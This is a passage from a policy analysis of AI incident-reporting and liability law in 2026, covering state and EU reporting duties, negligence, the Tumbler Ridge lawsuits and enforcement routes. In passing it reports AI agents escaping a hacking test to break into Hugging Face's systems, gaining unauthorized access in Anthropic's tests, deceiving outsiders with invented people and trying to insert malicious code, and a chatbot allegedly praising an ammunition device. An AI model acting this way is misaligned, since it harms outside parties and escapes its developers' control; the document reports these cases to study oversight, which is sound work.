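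The AI Office can request information before these questions are settled. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's hacking-test incidents, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies could still contest the requests, since lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

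### Classifying the incidents of 2026

The table below applies both definitions to the incidents in the previous section, using what was publicly known about them. It treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force. The EU column refers to the duty for general-purpose models.

| Incident | State definition | EU definition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear; California's office says not reportable | Unclear, but OpenAI notified authorities | Increase in catastrophic risk disputed; severity and testing exemption disputed |
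| Medicare portal | Not reportable | Not reportable | No injury, sign of deceiving OpenAI, or known serious harm |
| AISI's test | Not reportable | Not reportable | Model deceived outsiders, not its developer; no resulting harm found |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Not reportable | Unclear | No known deception of Anthropic; seriousness of the unauthorized access uncertain |
| Visa forms | Not reportable | Not reportable | No applications processed |
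| False police tip | Not reportable | Not reportable | Minimal harm |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Unclear | Unclear | Cases vary and need separate assessment |

None of the seven rows is clearly reportable under either definition. In AISI's most serious case, the agent's use of invented people was deceptive by any ordinary standard, but the fourth category covers only deception "against the frontier developer". AISI itself had no duty to report because it is an evaluator, not a frontier developer.

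These results cannot show what share of all AI incidents the laws cover. People found these cases and, for the most part, chose to disclose them, and nobody knows how they differ from the rest. The last row also combines 19 cases. Companies may have filed confidential reports about other incidents unknown to the public, so the table could be missing exactly the cases that the laws do cover. California's first annual summary may show how many reports the office has reviewed, but not how many incidents developers decided were not reportable.

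An incident that the AI laws leave out may still be reportable under an older law. Merken and Scarcella explain that companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information. These laws would cover an agent that leaked a hospital's patient records, but they would mostly not cover one that broke out of a test and was stopped before it reached anyone's data.

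### Companies and models outside the laws

The state laws apply only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply because developers can calculate their own computing use, and small companies know they are exempt. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, although they acknowledged in the same law that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

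A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate over time. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in four years could match the performance of a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors limited regulation, supports the law's narrow scope but wants California to keep the definition up to date.

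The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of who is covered, but it doesn't have to review what counts as a critical safety incident. The Legislature would have to adopt any change. New York's office has more freedom, because the RAISE Act lets it consider adding reporting requirements by regulation.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that computing power is the wrong thing to measure, because an agent's danger depends on how independently it acts, what tools it can use and where it is deployed. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

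The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, so extending the existing reporting duty to smaller developers would still miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents.

The EU Act partly does this for high-risk systems by requiring organizations that use them to tell the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. But the EU has postponed this and other duties, in most cases to December 2027. The American laws have no equivalent. If a bank's agent, built on a frontier model, caused a reportable incident, the model's developer would have to report it once it learned of it, but the bank would not have to tell the developer or the state.

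The argument for covering more than the largest models is convincing, but a reporting duty on everyone who runs an agent would be hard to enforce. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Most small businesses would not know they had a duty, and many could not tell whether a model had deceived anyone. A duty to report a few basic facts, and only after serious harm, would be much easier to follow. It would catch fewer near misses, but the developers of large models are better placed to detect those.

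### Adding near misses and internal use

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover internal use if the incident fits one of the four categories, so adding it would mainly help in the EU, where the exemption for testing makes it unclear whether internal use is covered. Adding near misses would greatly widen both the state and EU definitions.

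OpenAI's staff found a compromised software service on July 5. If such a change had made this a reportable near miss with a 72-hour deadline, the company would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Even the faster report might not have prevented the intrusion. Within three days, an official would have had to read it, understand its importance and persuade OpenAI to keep the hacking tests closed, without any power under SB 53 to order it. Writing the report would more likely have helped by forcing someone senior at OpenAI to consider the warning signs as a whole.

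Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more than harm and near misses. Their proposal also covers events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that reveal a safety or security failure. They argue that governments can define reportable events broadly because the existing reports are so short, and can keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures, an approach that resembles a graduated rule.

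The main objection is the number of reports. Developers and researchers were already reviewing tens of thousands of possible incidents in 2026, and banks have shown that companies that fear fines can flood an agency with reports. If developers filed 20,000 near misses a year and each took an official two hours to read, the work would occupy about 20 people full time. A national agency might be able to staff that, but it would be a lot for one state's emergency office, and three states would be reading many of the same reports.

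The quality of the reports also matters. The Reason Foundation worries that even SB 53's quarterly summaries could become a formality that buries real risks in paperwork. Narrow rules also make it clearer when a company has broken the law. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, which makes sense for research, but the scope of a legal duty to report them would be very uncertain because a developer could dispute whether a model's failed attempt to reach the internet could have hurt anyone.

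Developers can share some information without a legal duty to do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency about a new ability or early test results. Voluntary sharing is flexible and may be franker, but a developer can stop if the information becomes embarrassing.

Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden on companies by letting them report many events periodically, in anonymized or combined form, and requiring rapid reports only for a small group of severe incidents. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because a short first report can't provide what officials would most need to know after an event like the Hugging Face intrusion: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had received and whether the company had missed earlier warnings.

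GovAI would go further by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, specifying which records developers must keep, and requiring plans to fix what went wrong. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which would help an organization in Hugging Face's position. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors that would give companies some legal protection if they report. But that protection would make it harder to hold them accountable, and the same conflict between candor and accountability led Wei and Heim to consider separate systems.

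Legislators could avoid much of the argument over near misses by naming specific events instead of using the term "near miss". For example, a law could require a report whenever a frontier model gained unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. Staff could usually establish that from logs, without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased. The rule would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's four hacking-test cases. It would leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, because those models used public forms. It would also miss AISI's most serious case, in which the maintainer refused the malicious code. Requiring reports of attempts to insert malicious code as well would cover that case without making every failed login reportable.

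## What AI liability law covers, and how a monitor's warning changes it

An incident that a developer doesn't have to report can still lead to a lawsuit. Victims decide whether to sue, so they can do so even when an agency lacks authority or has chosen not to pursue a violation. But they have to prove that the company is responsible for what happened to them, and courts compensate only some kinds of harm.

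### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim in the United States succeeds only if it meets four requirements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person. The claimant must have suffered an injury of a kind that courts compensate, and the breach must have caused that injury.

When a company's own activity injures someone, the parties rarely dispute that the company owed a duty of care. Duty is a serious obstacle to a claim when a third person causes the injury, because people generally have no duty to protect someone from another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator.

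Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under this test, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. For example, omitting a $1,000 precaution that would have removed a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss is careless, since the expected loss is $5,000.

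To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the breach, and that the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

Product liability is based on a defect in the product rather than on the company's conduct, and the claimant must show that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw, an unreasonably dangerous design or an inadequate warning. A company can be liable for a manufacturing flaw even if it was careful, but design and warning claims are much closer to negligence. For design claims, many states require the claimant to describe a safer design that the company could have used.

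American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by a mother after her son's suicide, to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

A claimant who can show that the defendant broke a safety rule has a much easier case. In many states the violation settles the question of breach, and in California it creates a presumption that the defendant can try to rebut. But the rule must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. In an 1874 English case, a shipowner illegally failed to pen the sheep on his deck, and a storm washed them overboard. The sheep's owner lost his claim because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading.

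Victims may find it hard to use AI reporting laws in a lawsuit. A developer that hid a critical safety incident from California's Office of Emergency Services would be breaking the law, but a victim would still have to show that the reporting duty was meant to protect people like them and that a report would probably have prevented the injury.

Obeying the rules is useful evidence of care but usually doesn't defeat a claim. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery. Although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label, a jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval did not bar her claim.

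A legislature can make compliance a defense. A year before *Wyeth*, the Court blocked similar claims over medical devices that the FDA had reviewed closely, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own requirements.

Liability can therefore apply even when the harm broke no regulation. A Wisconsin family with a contaminated well could sue a farm with 600 cows even though the state's winter ban doesn't apply to that farm. The family would have to prove that the manure came from there, and right-to-farm laws protect farmers against some such suits. But a date-stamped satellite image that was useless to the regulator might help the family a good deal.

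### Harms that liability misses

A near miss gives nobody a claim for damages, however careless the company was. The same can be true of an error that a company makes but doesn't pass on. TransUnion, a credit agency, flagged many innocent people by using software that compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In a class action of 8,185 people, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could seek damages in federal court over the alerts. The other 6,332 also had false alerts in their files, but the Court held that these alerts had not concretely harmed them.

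Courts also usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, meaning lost money without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In 2015 a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began a methane leak that lasted almost four months. Thousands of households moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because there was no sensible way to limit who could claim. If a restaurant could sue, its suppliers could too, and so could their suppliers.

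Some losses are too small to sue over. If an AI agent overcharges two million customers by $4 each, the total is $8 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to get $4 back. A class action can combine the claims, unless the customers agreed in the small print to bring disputes individually.

Other victims can't trace the cause. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 people with a certain illness end up in the hospital, and that a chatbot's bad advice raises the number to 150 among its users. The advice caused a third of the 150 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Each patient can show only a 33% chance that the advice was the cause, short of "more likely than not", so all 150 could lose in court, including the 50 it injured. In 1980, California's courts relaxed the rules on causation for women injured by a drug that many companies had made, and divided the damages by market share. That helps when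 the victim can't identify the maker, but here the victim can't tell whether the product caused the injury.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a negligence claim

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, its claim could be strong on two elements and still fail.

It would have a good argument on breach, because OpenAI let its hacking test continue after one alert and paused it for only two days after another. A jury could easily think that a longer pause would have been a small burden compared with the risk. It could probably prove causation too, since OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible.

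The type of injury makes a negligence claim difficult. The agents took private code, and Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace credentials. Those losses are mostly financial, so OpenAI could argue that negligence law doesn't cover them and that it had no duty to prevent them. Hugging Face might reply that breaking into a live computer system damages property. It could also sue under the federal computer-crime statute, which allows suits over some intrusions that cost the victim $5,000 or more. But that statute requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's pursuit of a goal as the company's intention.

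If OpenAI had stopped the agents before they reached anyone else's systems, there would have been no claim, even with the same test and the same ignored alerts.

### What an alert proves

An alert matters most in deciding breach, meaning whether the company failed to take reasonable care, because a company that knows about a danger has to take more care than one with no reason to suspect it. In the invented example below, an attack does $50 million of harm, and a call to police prevents one planned attack in five. Each call costs $5,000 in police time and distress to the user, who is usually harmless.

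| What the company knows about a user | Chance of an attack | Expected harm a call prevents | Careless not to call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1 in 10 million | $1 | No |
| Software flagged a conversation | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | No |
| A trained reviewer was alarmed | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

An alert can make it careless not to call the police even when, as in the last row, 999 of every 1,000 calls would concern someone who was never going to attack anyone. This result also depends on valuing the harm of an undeserved police visit at $5,000. If the harm were valued at $20,000, the company would be right not to call.

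Jurors learn about one alert when they already know that the user it concerned went on to kill people. To judge the company's decision fairly, they would need to know how many similar alerts it received and what those users later did. Normally only the company has that information.

The alert can also affect the size of an award. California allows punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, if the plaintiff proves fraud, oppression or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or senior manager must have been involved. An alert that only a junior reviewer saw might therefore prove breach without supporting punitive damages.

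A company can be liable for negligence even if it didn't monitor its AI system, because courts also ask what it should have known. But that is harder to prove than what it did know, so companies still have some incentive to avoid monitoring. Good records can also help a defendant by showing that staff took an alert seriously and had sensible reasons for their decision.

### The warnings before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

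On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and people reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

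The conversations included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Lethbridge Herald (2026). OpenAI's systems flagged them several times in June 2025, and employees debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to a McGill University policy brief, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). Victims' families and others who later sued claim that two of the employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, as reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

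OpenAI was using something like enforcement discretion, although unlike most agencies it had also written the threshold itself.

The company has since lowered that threshold. O'Leary writes that the criteria now account for dangerous users who don't mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and that mental health experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to police. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

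Under the new threshold, some old alerts that staff had set aside would now justify a call. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said OpenAI would recheck past cases and report any that met the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, even if, like the new policy, it may sound like an admission. Allowing this would give companies a reason not to fix problems. The protection doesn't cover changes made before the injury. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said some of the work on the criteria took place "several months ago". If OpenAI loosened them before February 10, claimants could ask why nobody looked again at the accounts it had already banned.

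### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia, and 30 of the suits were filed in early September. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

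The first of the claimants' two arguments is that OpenAI should have warned the police. Duty is the hardest element of this claim to establish, because the killer was a user, not an employee or a product. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

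Even if a court extended the duty to chatbots, Stacey might not win. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so a general interest in shooting people would probably not be enough.

The other argument is that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving a duty, because a company that makes a danger worse is no longer a bystander. Mother Jones, an American magazine, has reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and suggested improvements to it, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. That defense addresses claims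 about what ChatGPT wrote, and would be less effective against the claim that staff should have alerted the police.

Causation is uncertain too. British Columbia asserts that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The families would normally have to show that a call would more likely than not have prevented it. If a call in June 2025 had a 40% chance of preventing the attack the following February, they would recover nothing on this argument, and if it had a 60% chance, they would recover in full. The chat logs should make it easier to judge what information the police would have had.

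How much the families can recover may depend on where the cases are heard. In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual claimants answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death law.

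On November 18, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 cases. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not ruled on that request by December 5. On December 3, she rejected the company's request to keep the chat logs secret and ordered most of them released on December 8, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives.

### Whether Canada will require a call to the police

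After the shooting, Eby called on the federal government to decide when AI companies must contact police, The Logic reported. The government responded with Bill C-34, which it introduced on June 10. The bill would create a regulator for social media and chatbots and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

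The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to break off a conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The chatbot duties do not expressly require anyone to call the police, but the company would have to publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying them and tell the regulator how often it did so. The government could add further measures by regulation, possibly including a duty to notify police.

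Geist (2026) had argued for roughly this balance in March, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, out of concern for users' privacy. Publishing the criteria would at least let outsiders criticize a threshold before someone died. But a company could keep a high threshold and still comply by describing it accurately.

A legal duty might not have changed OpenAI's June 2025 decision either. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told the Lethbridge Herald that a legal standard would probably not differ much from the company's existing policy. If legislators had copied OpenAI's "credible and imminent" threshold, the company could have reached the same conclusion without breaking any rule. A lower threshold would identify more dangerous people but also send the police to many more harmless ones.

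The bill is not yet law. A parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026) and was still considering the bill on December 5 (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### The state attorneys general's suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June.

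The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They also accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, as reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

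The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, according to Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. These laws typically ban unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms, and a state can often win penalties without proving that the deception injured a particular person. They can therefore address some harms that affect many people but are too small for any one victim to sue over. At a penalty of $1,000 per deceptive sale, for example, 100,000 sales would cost a company $100 million.

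Internal alerts could be important evidence here too, because a company that advertises its product as safe while its own monitors repeatedly show that it isn't will struggle to claim it made an honest mistake. But a broad standard gives attorneys general wide discretion over whom to sue, and it leaves companies less certain about what they must do than a threshold would.

Settlements can be far larger than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation of the state reporting laws. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

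### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

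Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Because the evidence about an AI system is mostly on its developer's computers, the directive helps claimants in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Claimants would probably ask for logs of a monitor's alerts. American courts routinely order such disclosure, but many European ones do not.

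The directive also sometimes requires courts to presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. They must presume a defect if the company withholds the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Compliance with safety rules is not a general defense, but a company isn't liable if following a legal requirement made the product defective.

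The directive covers a narrower range of injuries than of products. Victims can be compensated for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they did not use for work. Only individuals can claim. Hugging Face would get nothing under the directive for an intrusion like the one in July, because it is a company and the data was used for work. The directive's preamble also says that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

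Product liability law may also fail to cover bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too, and a claimant could reply that the software producing them is defective.

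In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law by providing for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presuming that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. It could have applied to harms that the product directive leaves out, if national law compensated them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of harms outside the product directive can still use national law and separate EU rules on privacy and discrimination, but they get no general help in proving what an AI system did.

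### Making developers pay for risks that no court could compensate

Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that it could never pay for, or that would leave no court to sue in. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the developer should also pay punitive damages for the larger catastrophe it risked.

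In the invented example below, an accident does $100 million of harm. A catastrophe does $10 trillion of harm, and no one could collect any of that in damages. A precaution costing $30 million would halve the risk of each.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected harm to society | $110 million | $55 million |
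| Expected ordinary damages | $10 million | $5 million |
| Expected damages with $1 billion in punitive damages per accident | $110 million | $55 million |

The precaution is worth $55 million to society, but under ordinary liability it would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer won't take it. Suppose a court adds punitive damages of $1 billion, which is the expected harm from a catastrophe ($100 million) divided by the 10% chance of an accident. The precaution then saves the developer the full $55 million, so the developer takes it.

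Punitive damages currently require malice or something close to it, and Weil would drop that requirement for these cases. He wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims need not prove carelessness. He would also require developers to carry insurance, because a $1 billion award has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying it. Insurers would have a reason to check a developer's precautions.

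The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out punitive damages of 145 times the victim's loss and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable. The award in the example is ten times the loss, slightly above that range. In 2007, the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Those people would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill. A statute could remove the malice requirement but could not override these limits.

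Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If it were one in 10,000, the right award in the example would be $10 billion, and if it were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100. Weil replies that regulators also have to guess at this risk, and that developers know more about it than courts or regulators do. But a jury would be guessing after hearing from two sets of paid experts, and an error could bankrupt a company or leave it with too little reason to be careful.

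The incentive works well only if the same precautions prevent both small accidents and catastrophes. In the example, a measure that halved the risk of accidents but did nothing about catastrophes would save the developer $55 million, though it would be worth only $5 million to society. A measure that reduced only the risk of catastrophe would save the developer nothing, unless the court lowered the award to account for the reduced risk. Weil wants larger awards where preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That is the right principle, but applying it would make the jury's task even harder.

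Critics can also object that developers don't receive all the benefits of AI. If a model helps find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that must pay for every risk but earns only part of the benefit may hold back a useful system or move to a country with more lenient courts. This objection supports subsidizing the benefits as much as it supports ignoring the risks, though a court can't order a subsidy.

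Finally, a court can award damages only after someone suffers a compensable injury. Under Weil's scheme, a developer would owe nothing if its agents nearly caused a disaster but hurt nobody, or if its first serious accident was the catastrophe itself.

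## What happens to harms that no rule covers

An agency can't punish a lawful harm, but investors, customers or neighbors may react to evidence of one, and advocacy groups can use it to press a company or a legislature. An official may find a more general law that applies. Legislators can also change the rules, which is why ELPC, the advocacy group in the Wisconsin trial, valued its records of lawful manure spreading. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people tried all of these routes, even though California's emergency office had said the state's reporting law did not apply.

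### What publicity does about lawful pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law doesn't limit the releases, and most of them are legal, so the inventory is useful for studying how publicity affects lawful harm.

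*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined the first publication of the data, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in the same industries.

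Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Publicity may not account for all of the decline. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the reporting duty began everywhere at once, which left no comparison group.

Some of the reported fall may also not reflect a real drop in pollution. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so a plant that drops just below that amount disappears from the data while still polluting. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that the readings did not always match the large drops companies reported.

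The best measurement of publicity's effect comes from workplace safety. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that had received large fines, usually $40,000 or more. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to separate the effect of the press release from the effect of the fine. An employer fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the first.

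After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

That is a huge effect for one press release, but Johnson's study concerns violations. Each release announced that a federal agency had caught an employer breaking the law, and nearby employers knew that the same law applied to them. When a harm is lawful, there is no violation to report, and nearby companies have no fine to fear. The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to the case of lawful harm, and the evidence there is weaker. Publicity probably does some good without a violation, but we shouldn't expect an effect as large as 73%.

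Journalists can also use the inventory to rank plants, because every plant reports the same chemicals in pounds. AI incident disclosures don't allow this kind of ranking; OpenAI's public list, for example, only describes individual cases.

### Louisiana's law on community air monitoring

Communities can collect evidence themselves if the equipment is cheap enough. Residents near Louisiana's petrochemical plants have used small air sensors, which can cost a few hundred dollars, and published the readings. Equipment that meets EPA's standards for regulatory monitoring often costs tens of thousands.

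In May 2024 Governor Jeff Landry signed the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act. The law bars people from using community readings to allege that a company has broken air-pollution rules unless the readings come from EPA-approved methods and equipment. A group that violates the law risks a fine of up to $32,500 a day, and up to $1 million more if the violation is intentional.

Supporters of Louisiana's law argued that bad data could lead to false accusations, and humidity can indeed distort the readings of cheap sensors. But an official can give a doubtful reading little weight, or send someone with a better instrument, without threatening the person who took it. EPA's super-emitter program would also have denied legal effect to data from unapproved instruments. Louisiana went further by penalizing people for how they use such data.

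Six community groups sued in federal court in May 2025, arguing that the law violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government. One of them, the Micah 6:8 Mission, said it had stopped posting readings online for fear of being fined. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, said she did not see how regulating monitoring programs violated anyone's constitutional rights.

The law is aimed at allegations of violations, so a group that described its readings only as evidence of lawful pollution might be safe. But a small charity is unlikely to risk $32,500 a day on that distinction. The law may therefore suppress evidence of lawful harm too, especially since residents often can't tell whether a plume is legal until somebody investigates.

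AI developers don't need a law like Louisiana's to keep outsiders from monitoring their tests, which run on their own computers.

### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

In early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He did not need SB 53 to investigate. Drecksler (2026), relaying a Politico report, writes that Bonta was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Bonta also had a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, in which he cleared the company's restructuring in return for binding security commitments.

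His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds, and both are much older than frontier AI:

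- the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices;
- the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against a condition that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

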